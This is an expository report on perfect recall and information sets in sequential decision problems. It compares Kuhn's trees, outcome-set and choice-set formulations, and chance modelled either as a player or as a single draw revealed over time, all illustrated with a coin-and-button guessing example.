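# Perfect recall and adapted choices in sequential decision problems with imperfect information

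## Decision trees, chance moves and information sets

Decision theory and game theory both study *sequential decision problems*, in which agents act in several steps. A doctor orders a test, reads the result and picks a treatment. A poker player looks at a card, bets, watches the other player bet, and then calls or folds. Such problems involve *imperfect information* when an agent has to act without knowing everything that has happened so far. The usual model is a tree with a list of the points the agent cannot tell apart.

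An agent has *perfect recall* if, whenever it acts, it still knows everything it knew and remembers everything it did on earlier occasions. A choice is *adapted* if it depends on chance events only through what the agent can determine when choosing. For example, a gambler's bet can depend on the result of the last spin, but not on the result of the next one.

### Where the model comes from

*Lectures on the Theory of Games* (Kuhn, 2003) traces the central problem of game theory to Göttingen in 1926, where the mathematician John von Neumann asked how each player must play to get the most favourable result. Von Neumann published a first paper on the subject in 1928 and, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, the book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. The book introduced the *extensive form*, which describes a game step by step, including who can act at each step, what they can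 do and what they know. According to *Trees and Decisions* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2003), the 1944 book already linked the course of a game to a collection of ever smaller sets of possible outcomes.

Harold Kuhn recast the extensive form as a tree in the sense of graph theory in two papers, published in 1950 and 1953. His version was more general because it dropped a requirement of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, that all the points a player cannot tell apart lie the same number of steps from the start. Under that requirement, a player could always tell how many steps had been taken. De Gruyter Brill writes in its blurb for Kuhn's lectures that his model "quickly supplanted" the older one. This is a publisher's claim about its own book, but current lecture notes and textbooks do use trees of Kuhn's kind. In the 1953 paper he also distinguished players who remember what they knew and did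 from players who do not.

### The tree

This report uses one small example throughout. A fair coin lands heads or tails. The agent sees the result and presses one of two buttons, a or b. The agent then guesses how the coin landed, and gets 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The button has no effect on the payoff, but it gives the agent a past action to remember or forget. The task is trivial for an agent that remembers what it saw, so any difficulty must come from forgetting.

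A tree consists of *nodes* and directed edges between them. Bonanno (2015), an open-access game theory textbook, defines a tree by the property that no edge leads to the starting node, the *root*, and exactly one edge leads to every other node. So only one path leads from the root to each node, and a node determines the whole history that led to it. In chess, two orders of play that produce the same position on the board lead to two different nodes.

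A node with no edge leading out of it is *terminal*. Every other node is a *move*, a point at which something is still open. An *outcome* is one complete path from the root to a terminal node. Kuhn was careful to separate a move, which is the occasion for selecting something, from a *choice*, which is the thing selected. White's first turn in chess is a move, and advancing the king's pawn two squares is a choice. (Many authors write "decision node" for a move and "play" or "terminal history" for an outcome.)

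In the example, each outcome has a three-letter name that gives the coin, the button and the guess, in that order. HaT is the path on which the coin lands heads and the agent presses a, then guesses tails. The guess is right when the first and last letters match.

| Stage | Nodes | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the root | chance settles the coin: heads 1/2, tails 1/2 |
| Button | H, T | the agent presses a or b |
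| Guess | Ha, Hb, Ta, Tb | the agent guesses heads or tails |
| End | HaH, HaT, HbH, HbT, TaH, TaT, TbH, TbT | payoff 1 for HaH, HbH, TaT and TbT, otherwise 0 |

That makes fifteen nodes, of which seven are moves and eight are terminal.

Each node in the table can also be read as the set of outcomes that are still possible once it is reached. H is then the set of outcomes that remain after the coin lands heads, namely HaH, HaT, HbH and HbT. The root is the set of all eight outcomes, Ha is the pair HaH and HaT, and a terminal node holds a single outcome. Moving down the tree means going from a set to one of its subsets, and two nodes on different branches have no outcome in common. This reading preserves the structure of the tree as long as every non-terminal node has at least two successors. If a node had only one, the two would contain the same outcomes and so be the same set. Alós-Ferrer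 and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, favour this reading because it turns nodes into events in the sense of probability theory, which the classical theory of decisions under uncertainty can handle. It also lets one write a choice as a set of outcomes.

The root of the example is a *chance move*, where a random event rather than an agent determines what comes next. Each branch out of a chance move has a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I* (Rapsch, 2024) describes the standard approach as assigning chance moves to an extra player, "nature", who has no interests and follows fixed probabilities. If a path passes through several chance moves, the probabilities of the branches it takes at those moves are multiplied. This example has only one chance move, the coin, which contributes a factor of 1/2 to the probability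 of every outcome.

The *payoff* is a number attached to each outcome. Kuhn took it to be money and assumed that players want as much of it as possible. He added in a note that getting from preferences to measurable utility is "quite a subtle step" when the model is applied beyond card games. The coin example doesn't require this step, because its payoffs of 1 and 0 only record whether the guess was right.

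### Information sets

The model so far does not specify what the agent knows. The tree in the table would be the same for an agent with a perfect memory and for one who forgets the coin as soon as it is out of sight. Kuhn distinguishes these agents by their *information sets*. An information set is a set of moves that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to choose. Each of an agent's moves belongs to exactly one information set.

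Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*, require that all moves in an information set belong to the same agent and offer the same choices. If an agent could guess heads or tails at one move but only press a button at another, it could tell from its options which move it was at. H and Ha therefore cannot share an information set. Kuhn also required that no path pass through the same information set twice, a condition that Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, note was part of his definition of a game. Later authors dropped this condition, but all the versions of the coin example satisfy it.

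Card games are the classic source of information sets with more than one move. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) uses Kuhn's three-card poker as an illustration. Two players each get one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack, and then bet. A player who opens the betting with the queen may be at either of two moves in the same information set, one where the opponent holds the king and one where the opponent holds the jack. Chess is a game of *perfect information*, which means that every information set contains a single move.

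An agent has imperfect information if some information set contains more than one move, whatever the reason the agent can't tell them apart. It has imperfect recall only if it has forgotten something it knew or did at one of its own earlier moves.

In one variant of the example, the agent never sees the coin but remembers which button it pressed. In another, the agent sees the coin, presses a button, and then forgets the coin but not the button. In both cases, the agent cannot tell Ha from Ta, or Hb from Tb, when it guesses, so the information sets at the guess are identical. Yet only the second agent has forgotten anything, because it could tell H from T when it pressed the button and the first agent could not. Detecting a failure of recall therefore requires comparing an agent's later information sets with its earlier ones.

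### Four versions of the example

From here on the agent always sees the coin before it presses a button, so H and T are separate information sets. The four versions differ only in what the agent can tell apart when it guesses.

| Version | Information sets at the guess | Information sets in all | Pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | {Ha}, {Hb}, {Ta}, {Tb} | 6 | 64 |
| Coin forgotten | {Ha, Ta}, {Hb, Tb} | 4 | 16 |
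| Button forgotten | {Ha, Hb}, {Ta, Tb} | 4 | 16 |
| Both forgotten | {Ha, Hb, Ta, Tb} | 3 | 8 |

With full memory the agent has both perfect information and perfect recall. Perfect recall fails in the other three versions. In the middle two, the agent forgets either the coin, which it observed, or the button, which was its own action. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, formally distinguish memory of past information from memory of past actions, and perfect recall in their setting requires both.

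The last column counts *pure strategies*. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one choice for each of the agent's information sets. In Kuhn's equivalent wording, as Heymann and colleagues report it, a strategy assigns an alternative to every move and is constant on each information set. This wording makes it easier to see how forgetting limits an agent's options. An agent with full memory can use any of the 64 ways to assign a choice to each of the six moves H, T, Ha, Hb, Ta and Tb. An agent who has forgotten the coin can use only the 16 that give the same guess at Ha as at Ta, and the same guess at Hb as at Tb.

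The number of plans is the product of the numbers of choices at each information set. Every information set in the example offers two choices, so six of them give 2⁶ = 64 plans, four give 2⁴ = 16 and three give 2³ = 8. In one of Bonanno's exercises, a company board member has three decision nodes with three options at each, and so has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies. The number of plans grows quickly with the number of information sets, and ten sets with two choices each give 1,024 plans.

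A plan must include choices for situations that the plan itself rules out. An agent that intends to press a after heads still needs a guess for Hb, even though it will never reach Hb if it follows the plan. Leyton-Brown and Wright stress this point, which explains why the example has as many as 64 plans. Each plan leads to one outcome if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Each side of the coin has four possible outcomes, so there are only 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. With full memory, four plans lead to each pair, and they differ only in guesses that never come up.

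The two versions with 16 plans differ in how many pairs of outcomes the agent can bring about. When the agent forgets the button, its 16 plans lead to all 16 possible pairs, so forgetting the button removes only duplicate plans. When the agent forgets the coin, its 16 plans lead to only 12 pairs, because an agent that presses the same button after heads and tails must also make the same guess after both. For example, it cannot press button a and guess correctly after both heads and tails. When the agent forgets both the button and the coin, 8 pairs remain.

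To compare plans one needs their *expected payoff*: the payoff of each outcome, weighted by the probability that the outcome comes about under the plan, and summed over all outcomes. In symbols, for a plan *s*,

*U*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *s*) · *u*(*z*),

where *z* runs over the outcomes and *u*(*z*) is the payoff of *z*. For a pure strategy *P*(*z* | *s*) is easy to find. It is zero if the path *z* contains a choice that the plan does not make. Otherwise it is the product of the probabilities at the chance moves along the path.

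The plan "press a and guess heads, whatever the coin shows" leads to HaH and TaH with probability 1/2 each, so its expected payoff is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2. It requires no memory, so it exists in all four versions. The plan "press a, then guess what the coin showed" leads to HaH and TaT and has an expected payoff of 1. It needs different guesses at Ha and Ta, so it exists only when the agent remembers everything or forgets only the button. Of the 64 plans available with full memory, 16 have an expected payoff of 1, 16 have 0 and 32 have 1/2. When the agent has forgotten both the coin and the button, each of the 8 available plans makes the same guess whatever the coin showed, so each has an expected payoff of exactly 1/2.

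## What a choice is and when it is available at a node

All moves in one information set must offer the same choices, because game theorists assume that an agent always knows its *menu*, the options open to it at the move it has reached. *Specifying Nodes as Sets of Actions* (Streufert, 2012) writes this condition as *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*) for any two moves *x* and *y* in the same information set, where *F*(*x*) is the set of actions available at *x*.

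The coin example shows what goes wrong without the rule. Suppose the agent has forgotten both the coin and the button when it guesses, so its information set is {Ha, Hb, Ta, Tb} and every plan has an expected payoff of 1/2. Now add a third option, "pass", at Ta and Tb only. The agent can then infer that the coin landed tails if "pass" is available and heads if it isn't, so it can always guess correctly, which raises its expected payoff to 1. Because it can tell {Ha, Hb} from {Ta, Tb}, it has the information sets of an agent that has forgotten only the button.

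The rule still allows for agents who don't know whether an action will work. A person facing a door that may be locked doesn't know whether "open the door" is possible. A modeller can instead give this person the option "turn the handle", which is available in both cases, and let the door open at one move and stay shut at the other. The person then knows which options are available but is uncertain what turning the handle will do.

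### Choices as labelled edges

In Kuhn's model, the modeller first draws a tree of nodes and edges, then groups the moves into information sets and labels each edge. A choice is a label at an information set, or equivalently the group of edges there that carry this label. For an agent that has forgotten the coin but remembers pressing a, the choice "guess heads" consists of the edges from Ha to HaH and from Ta to TaH.

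The same-menu rule requires the same labels at both moves, but it does not determine which edge at Ha shares a label with which edge at Ta. For example, we can relabel the edges for the agent that has forgotten both the coin and the button, with "right" on the edges to HaH, HbH, TaT and TbT and "wrong" on the other four. The tree, the payoffs and the information sets stay the same, but the agent can now get 1 for certain by selecting "right". These labels would suit an agent with a machine that reads the coin and fills in the guess. With two edges at each of four moves, there are 2³ = 8 ways to sort the edges into two choices, and the information sets do not determine which of the eight the agent faces.

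### Choices as sets of outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern described both nodes and choices as sets of outcomes, without using edges or labels. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger later extended this account to trees of almost any size. A choice is the set of outcomes that remain possible if the agent selects it. It can contain outcomes from several branches, so it is a union of nodes and need not be a node itself.

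For an agent that presses a button without having seen the coin, the choice "press a" is the set of four outcomes {HaH, HaT, TaH, TaT}. An agent that has seen the coin has two separate choices: "press a after heads", which is {HaH, HaT}, and "press a after tails", which is {TaH, TaT}.

The agent that has not seen the coin chooses the four-outcome set without knowing whether it is at H or at T. The next node is the intersection of the current node and the choice, which is Ha at H and Ta at T. The same choice leads to different nodes because the coin toss has already ruled out half of the outcomes.

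A set of outcomes comes with no label to show where the agent can select it, so the account needs a rule for this. Overlap between the choice and the node is not enough. The set {HaH, HaT} overlaps the root, but nobody can press a button after heads before the coin has landed. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, define the *immediate predecessors* of a choice *c* as

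*P*(*c*) = { *x* : ↑*x* = ↑*y* \ ↓*c* for some node *y* ⊆ *c* }.

Here ↑*x* is the set of nodes that contain *x*, which are *x* itself and every node before it, and ↓*c* is the set of nodes that lie entirely inside *c*. The backslash removes the nodes in ↓*c* from ↑*y*. On the path from a node inside *c* back towards the root, the first node that is not entirely inside *c* is an immediate predecessor of *c*. The choice *c* is *available* at *x* exactly when *x* belongs to *P*(*c*).

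For the unseen coin, let *c* be {HaH, HaT, TaH, TaT}. The nodes inside *c* are Ha, Ta and the four terminal nodes below them. The nodes that contain Ha are Ha itself, H and the root. Removing Ha leaves H and the root, which together are ↑H, so H belongs to *P*(*c*). Starting from the terminal node HaH gives the same result, since both HaH and Ha are removed. The other branch gives T in the same way, so *P*(*c*) = {H, T}.

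For "press a after heads" the same steps give *P*({HaH, HaT}) = {H}. The choice is not available at the root, because H lies between the root and Ha and is not inside the choice. It is not available at Ha either, because the agent has already pressed the button and every outcome still possible is in the choice.

### Deriving information sets from choices

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger require any two different choices *c* and *c*′ of the same agent to satisfy

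if *P*(*c*) ∩ *P*(*c*′) ≠ ∅, then *P*(*c*) = *P*(*c*′) and *c* ∩ *c*′ = ∅.

In words, two choices that share one immediate predecessor share all of them, and they have no outcome in common.

The same-menu rule is the requirement that the choices share all predecessors. Suppose an agent had both {HaH, HaT, TaH, TaT} and {HaH, HaT} as choices. Both would be available at H, but only the larger set would be available at T, so the agent could infer the coin's outcome from the menu. The formula excludes this pair because *P* is {H, T} for the first set and {H} for the second.

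The choices on a menu must be disjoint, so selecting one rules out everything that another would have left possible. An agent that has forgotten both the coin and the button can have the menu "guess heads" and "guess tails", or the menu "right" and "wrong". It cannot have "guess heads" and "right" on the same menu, because both contain HaH and HbH.

Each selection at a move must also lead to exactly one of the nodes directly below that move, and each of those nodes must have at least one selection that leads to it. If "press a after heads" were the only choice available at H, no selection would lead to Hb, which would violate this condition.

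Under these conditions, the modeller does not have to list the information sets separately, because they are the sets *P*(*c*), one for each menu. The table gives *P*(*c*) for the choices that amount to guessing heads in the four versions of the example. The corresponding choices for tails have the same immediate predecessors.

| Version | Choices that amount to guessing heads | Their immediate predecessors |
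|---|---|---|
| Full memory | {HaH}, {HbH}, {TaH}, {TbH} | {Ha}, {Hb}, {Ta}, {Tb} |
| Coin forgotten | {HaH, TaH}, {HbH, TbH} | {Ha, Ta}, {Hb, Tb} |
| Button forgotten | {HaH, HbH}, {TaH, TbH} | {Ha, Hb}, {Ta, Tb} |
| Both forgotten | {HaH, HbH, TaH, TbH} | {Ha, Hb, Ta, Tb} |

Choices determine information sets, but the same information set is compatible with different sets of available choices. In Kuhn's model, for example, the eight ways of sorting the edges correspond to eight ways of dividing the same eight outcomes into two choices.

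Action labels therefore become unnecessary. In Kuhn's model a label identifies which edges the agent selects together, but a set of outcomes already contains this information and also shows, through *P*(*c*), where the choice is available. A modeller may still write "press a" as a convenient name for {HaH, HaT}, but no definition depends on the name. Without labels, however, nothing shows that {HaH, HaT} and {TaH, TaT} involve the same physical button. Recurring labels are often easier to work with in a repeated game, where players face the same options every round.

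The choices on one menu divide the outcomes still possible at the information set. For the unseen coin, "press a" and "press b" split all eight outcomes into two groups of four. Rapsch connects this with Leonard Savage's theory of decisions under uncertainty, in which an *act* assigns a consequence to every state of the world. In a tree, a strategy takes the place of an act and assigns a choice to every move. Rapsch also extends the account to choices that vary with the scenario.

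Defining choices as sets of outcomes also makes it easy to let several agents decide at the same node. Suppose two people each raise their left or right hand at the same moment. The four outcomes are LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the first person's hand. The first person's choice "left" is {LL, LR} and the second person's is {LL, RL}. If both select "left", the outcome is LL, the only one in both sets. None of the four choices in this problem is a node, because the tree has only a root and four terminal nodes. Kuhn's model allows only one player at each move, so one of the two people has to go first, and an information set with two moves hides that person's selection from the other.

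### What the equivalence with graphs covers

Under fairly mild conditions, one can translate a model from either account into the other without losing anything. *Large extensive form games* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2013) replaces each node with the set of complete paths through it, as in the coin example. One node comes before another in the graph exactly when its set contains the other's set, so inclusion alone is enough to recover the graph.

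A choice given as a label at an information set becomes the union of all the nodes that edges with this label lead to. To convert sets back into labelled edges, one draws an edge from each move *x* to the nodes directly below it. If one agent decides at *x*, the edge to *x* ∩ *c* gets the label *c*. For the agent that has forgotten the coin, this turns {HaH, TaH} into the two edges labelled "guess heads" at Ha and Ta.

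Translating whole models between the two accounts, including choices and information sets, still requires every move to have at least two successors. It also requires that no path pass through an information set twice, which the outcome-set account's definitions already rule out. If several agents decide at one node, a modeller who wants a Kuhn tree must first put their decisions in order, as with the raised hands.

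The tree must also be *discrete*, which for Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger means that one can retrace the history of every move in finitely many steps. This is weaker than requiring a finite tree, since an agent may have a continuum of options, such as any number between 0 and 1, and a game may go on forever. In one of their examples, an agent can stop or continue at each of the times 1, 2, 3 and so on. The outcomes are the possible stopping times and ∞, which stands for never stopping. The move at time *t* is the set {*t*, *t* + 1, …, ∞}, "stop" is {*t*}, and "continue" is {*t* + 1, *t* + 2, …, ∞}. Each move comes after finitely many others, but there is no last move before the outcome ∞. A graph needs no terminal node for ∞, because the endless path already represents it.

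The definitions are also simpler in a discrete tree. Three of the four conditions on choices in their general theory reduce to the single condition that selections at a move lead to the nodes directly below it. A chapter of their 2016 book, *Discrete Extensive Forms*, keeps the freedom to start from either complete paths or nodes. This freedom disappears in continuous time, where no node has a next node and so there is no edge to label. Sets of outcomes can still be used there. An outcome is a function that gives the action at each time, and a node at time *t* is the set of all functions that agree at all times before *t*.

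In games with infinite paths, a choice can contain superfluous outcomes. An agent that decides on one branch may have a choice that includes the outcome of an infinite path on another branch, even though the agent never decides along that path. Removing that outcome changes neither *P*(*c*) nor anything else of importance. Streufert's *Concisely Specifying Choices in an Outcome-Set Form* proposes a condition called "conciseness", which requires modellers to define choices without superfluous outcomes, and finds broad classes of infinite games that violate it.

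### Nodes as sets of past choices

The outcome-set account describes a node by what can still happen, but one can also describe it by what has already happened. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook (1994) identifies each node with the sequence of actions that leads to it. *Specifying Nodes as Sets of Choices* (Streufert 2015) shows that the set of past choices is enough to identify a node, regardless of their order, provided that no path passes through an information set twice and each information set has its own choices. One can always meet the second requirement by renaming actions.

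In the example of the agent that has forgotten the coin, let a₁ be pressing a after heads, a₂ pressing a after tails, and g guessing heads after pressing a. The root is the empty set, H is {heads}, Ha is {heads, a₁} and HaH is {heads, a₁, g}. Nodes gain elements along a path, whereas in the outcome-set account they lose them. A choice is available at a node if it is not already in the set and adding it produces another node. So g is available at {heads, a₁} and at {tails, a₂}, and these two nodes form its information set. As with *P*(*c*), the choices determine the information sets.

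Streufert makes such a collection of sets a tree by requiring every non-empty finite node to have exactly one *last choice*, meaning a choice whose removal leaves another node. The last choice of {heads, a₁} is a₁, because {heads} is a node and {a₁} is not. The collection {}, {r}, {d}, {r, d} violates this condition because removing either r or d from {r, d} leaves a node, so two different paths would lead to {r, d}.

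The set of choices leading to a node determines their order, even when players can act in different orders. Suppose chance decides which of two people to ask first, and neither person knows whether the other has already answered. If both say yes, the two possible orders lead to different sets, because one contains chance's choice "first person first" and the other contains "second person first". Streufert proves in general that if two choices can occur in either order, some other choice on the path determines which comes first.

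This description is useful for calculations over past choices. For example, if the agents randomise independently at each information set, the probability of a node is the product of the probabilities of the choices in its set. Streufert uses the format to study beliefs at information sets that players reach with probability zero, and finds that part of the problem has the same mathematics as early work on the foundations of probability, with choices corresponding to states and nodes to events.

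*The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games* (Streufert, 2020) sorts the many ways of writing down a game into five groups. The table shows the node Ha and the choice g in each group.

| Style | The node Ha | The choice g |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and choices both abstract, as in Kuhn's model | a point named Ha | a label |
| Nodes as sequences of choices | (heads, a₁) | a label |
| Nodes as sets of choices | {heads, a₁} | a label |
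| Choices as sets of nodes | a point named Ha | the terminal nodes HaH and TaH |
| Nodes and choices both as sets of outcomes | {HaH, HaT} | {HaH, TaH} |

Streufert compares styles using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structure-preserving maps. Every game in the abstract style has an equivalent in the sequence style. Such a game also has an equivalent in the choice-set style if no path passes through an information set twice. These translations preserve perfect information and Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, a combination of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan. The 2020 paper leaves the last two styles in the table to future research, so their link to Kuhn's model depends on the direct constructions of Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger.

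*Specifying a Game-Theoretic Extensive Form as an Abstract 5-ary Relation* (2021) returns to explicit labels and describes a game, apart from its payoffs and probabilities, as a single set of quintuples. Each quintuple lists a player, a situation (the name of an information set), a node, an action and the successor node. The coin example needs fourteen quintuples, one for each edge. For the agent that has forgotten the coin, one of them is (agent, "after pressing a", Ha, "heads", HaH). The same-menu rule requires that any two nodes listed with the same situation also be listed with the same actions.

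## Two ways to model chance: a chance player or a single draw at the start

So far, the chance player, "nature", has made the coin toss as a move in the tree. In probability theory, a single lottery settles everything random before anyone acts, and the agent learns about the result bit by bit. Both models describe the same problem for one coin toss, but they are no longer equivalent when randomness unfolds in continuous time, as in many models of share prices.

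### Chance as a player

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted the rules of a game to be complete, so they treated every uncertainty as uncertainty about what some player does. As Rapsch (2025) notes in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, this removes any difference between information about a coin and information about an opponent, so information sets cover both.

Nature's probabilities at a chance move can depend on earlier chance moves. Suppose Nature first picks rain for tomorrow with probability 1/2, then repeats tomorrow's weather the next day with probability 3/4. Two days of rain then have probability 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8. One can split any joint distribution over a sequence of random events in this way, into the probability of each event given the earlier ones. According to Rapsch, a chance player can therefore reproduce any random process in discrete time, provided the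 sets of possible values are regular enough.

### Private information as a chance move

A firm that doesn't know its competitor's costs doesn't know the competitor's payoffs either. This is *incomplete information*, which differs from imperfect information in that players don't know all the rules of the game.

Incomplete information seems to lead to an infinite regress. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding a chance move at the start of the game. Chance draws a *type* for each player from a joint distribution *R*\* that all players know. A firm's type consists of its costs, its financial resources and whatever it knows about the other firm. Each player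 learns only its own type. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information, because the players now know all the rules and lack only information about a past chance move.

A player of type *c*ᵢ assigns the conditional probability *R*\*(*c*ⁱ | *c*ᵢ) to the other players having the types *c*ⁱ. Suppose two firms each have low or high costs. Under *R*\*, both have low costs with probability 0.4, both have high costs with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A low-cost firm then assigns probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 to the other firm having low costs, and a high-cost firm assigns this probability 0.2. The same numbers determine beliefs about beliefs. If firm 1 has low costs, it assigns probability 0.8 to firm 2 having low costs and therefore being 80% sure that firm 1 does too.

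This only works if all the players' beliefs are conditional probabilities of a single *R*\*, a condition Harsanyi calls consistency. Suppose firm 1 instead believes that firm 2 has low costs with probability 0.8 whatever its own costs are, while firm 2 keeps the beliefs above. Firm 1's beliefs imply that the two firms' costs are independent, but firm 2's imply that they are correlated. No *R*\* fits both, so a chance player with one fixed set of probabilities cannot represent both firms' beliefs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi showed that *R*\* is essentially unique if it exists.

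The draw need not be a real event. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls it a metaphor, since game theorists claim only that the equilibrium analysis works as if players had started out equally ignorant and then learned their types. Harsanyi also gave another interpretation, in which the players themselves are drawn at random from populations of different types.

Rapsch considers the players' information about nature's draw essential to Harsanyi's model, but not nature's role as a player. A modeller can therefore drop nature as a player, keep the possible results of the draw, and specify what each agent learns about them.

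### One draw, revealed over time

A *scenario* ω specifies how everything left to chance turns out, and Ω is the set of all scenarios. A lottery picks one scenario at the start without revealing it. An event is a set of scenarios, and an agent can *settle* an event if it can tell whether the event contains the actual scenario.

The events an agent can settle at a given time form a *sigma-algebra*, a collection that contains Ω and is closed under complement and countable union. An agent that can tell whether it rained can also tell whether it stayed dry. An agent that can settle each event on a list can also settle whether at least one of them happened. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning you can number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on.

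A *filtration* is a family of sigma-algebras 𝓕(*t*), indexed by time, that never shrinks, meaning that 𝓕(*s*) ⊆ 𝓕(*t*) whenever *s* ≤ *t*. In the coin example, Ω is {heads, tails}. Before the agent sees the coin, it knows only whether the impossible event ∅ and the certain event Ω have occurred. Afterwards it also knows whether {heads} and {tails} have occurred. An agent that forgets the coin before guessing again knows only about ∅ and Ω, so no filtration describes its information. A filtration also covers only *exogenous information*, which is information about the scenario. Knowledge of which button the agent pressed is *endogenous information*, and the model has to represent it in some other way.

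After the agent sees the coin, its information partitions Ω into the cells {heads} and {tails}. It knows which cell contains the scenario, so it can tell whether an event has occurred exactly when that event is a union of cells. The cells {heads} and {tails} correspond to the information sets {H} and {T} in the tree with a chance player. If the agent hasn't seen the coin, the only cell is Ω, which corresponds to the information set {H, T}.

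The correspondence also holds for countably infinitely many cells. Suppose someone tosses the coin until it first lands heads, and let scenario *n* be the one in which this takes *n* tosses. The case in which heads never comes up has probability zero and can be left out. An agent that has watched *t* tosses has the cells {1}, {2}, …, {*t*} and {*t* + 1, *t* + 2, …}. The next toss splits the last cell in two, just as a chance move splits a node. A chance player that picks heads with probability 1/2 at every toss reaches scenario *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, and a lottery at the start can assign this same probability to *n*. Rapsch points out that, in general, a filtration on a scenario space with countably many cells is a special case of the nested sets that make up decision trees.

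### Information that no partition describes

Now let the scenario be a number ω between 0 and 1, picked uniformly at random, and let the coin land heads if ω ≤ 1/2. Suppose the agent can tell whether an event has occurred if and only if the event or its complement is countable. These events form a sigma-algebra, which Rapsch uses to show how information can differ from a partition.

For any single number, the agent can tell whether ω is that number. If a partition described the agent's information, each cell would therefore be a single number, and the agent would know everything about the scenario. But the agent cannot tell whether the coin landed heads, because both the interval from 0 to 1/2 and the rest of the range contain uncountably many numbers. Knowing whether ω lies in the interval would require combining uncountably many answers, and the model doesn't assume agents can do this.

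The agent's guess can depend on ω only through events it can settle, so it guesses heads either at countably many numbers or at all but countably many. A countable set has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so the agent makes the same guess with probability 1. Its expected payoff is 1/2, the same as if it had never seen the coin. An agent whose information was the partition into single numbers would always guess correctly and get a payoff of 1.

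This sigma-algebra is contrived, but the standard one on this interval doesn't come from a partition either. The standard one is the smallest sigma-algebra that contains all subintervals, and it contains every set with exactly one number but not every set of numbers.

### Why a chance player cannot produce Brownian motion

*Brownian motion* is a continuous random path. Its changes over separate stretches of time are independent, and its change over a stretch of length *h* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *h*. The path is not constant over any stretch of time, however short. Brownian motion is a common model of noise in finance, economics and engineering.

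A chance player that generated such a path step by step would use the path so far to pick the next value, but in continuous time there is no next moment. Rapsch shows that if this player remembers its past moves, some of its plans fail to lead to exactly one outcome, so the tree no longer works as a model of decisions. Plans are certain to lead to exactly one outcome only if each action stays in force for at least a short while. A chance player can therefore generate a process that jumps and then stays constant for a while, such as a count of incoming phone calls, but not Brownian motion.

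Rapsch also considers a chance player that remembers nothing and has only one information set at each time. Each of its plans is a whole path, fixed in advance, and leads to exactly one outcome. A lottery over such plans is effectively a single draw at the start. Rapsch finds it odd to make the chance player forgetful just so that the model works, and adds that this still doesn't explain how the other agents' choices can depend on what they have learned.

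In the scenario model, each scenario contains a complete Brownian path, so nobody has to construct it. 𝓕(*t*) consists of the events whose occurrence can be determined from the path up to time *t*.

### Stochastic decision forests

Control theorists have long combined Brownian motion with filtrations without using a decision tree. They typically define a strategy as a random process and allow only those processes for which a certain equation has a unique solution. Rapsch objects that this makes the choices available to an agent now depend on what it will do later. A *stochastic decision forest* is meant to avoid this by using trees to represent what agents do and sigma-algebras to represent what they learn about chance.

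The forest contains one tree for each scenario. In the coin example, removing the root of the original tree leaves two trees with seven nodes each, a heads tree that starts at H and a tails tree that starts at T. The lottery picks the tree in which the agent acts, and the agent may not know which one it is in.

The model must also specify which moves in different trees are the same decision point. A *random move* *x* does this by assigning to each scenario in some event *D*(*x*) a move in that scenario's tree. Every move must belong to at least one random move. The coin example has three random moves.

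| Random move | In the heads tree | In the tails tree |
|---|---|---|
| *press* | H | T |
| *guess after a* | Ha | Ta |
| *guess after b* | Hb | Tb |

A random move is not an information set. *Press* matches H with T whether or not the agent has seen the coin. An *exogenous information structure* specifies what the agent knows, by attaching to each random move *x* a sigma-algebra 𝓕(*x*) of events within *D*(*x*). It never loses information if it satisfies the following condition, which Rapsch calls admitting recall:

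if *x* comes before *y* and *E* ∈ 𝓕(*x*), then *E* ∩ *D*(*y*) ∈ 𝓕(*y*).

In words, if the agent can settle an event at *x*, then it can still settle the part of that event within *D*(*y*) at *y*. The intersection with *D*(*y*) is necessary because a random move may exist in only some scenarios. In one of Rapsch's examples, the holder of an option can exercise it only until the price of a security first reaches 2. The decision whether to exercise at time *t* exists only in the scenarios where the price has stayed below 2 until then.

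Random moves usually form a tree of their own, with *press* at the root in the coin example. This tree shows which information came earlier. Rapsch still needs the forest underneath, because the tree of random moves doesn't record that only one scenario is real. The tree can contain a path whose random moves don't all exist in any one scenario.

### Five of eight information structures never lose information

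Rapsch illustrates the definitions with two scenarios and two steps, each with two options. This is the coin example without its payoffs. Here the agent doesn't necessarily see the coin before it presses a button.

With only two scenarios, an agent at a random move either knows how the coin landed or does not. The three random moves therefore give 2³ = 8 information structures.

| At *press* | At *guess after a* | At *guess after b* | Loses information? |
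|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | unknown | unknown | no |
| unknown | known | known | no |
| unknown | known | unknown | no |
| unknown | unknown | known | no |
| known | known | known | no |
| known | known | unknown | yes, after b |
| known | unknown | known | yes, after a |
| known | unknown | unknown | yes, after either button |

An agent that doesn't know the coin when it presses a button has no knowledge of the coin to forget, so all four combinations of knowing or not knowing it at the two guesses are allowed. An agent that does know the coin must still know it at both guesses, so only one of the four combinations is allowed. This gives five structures in total.

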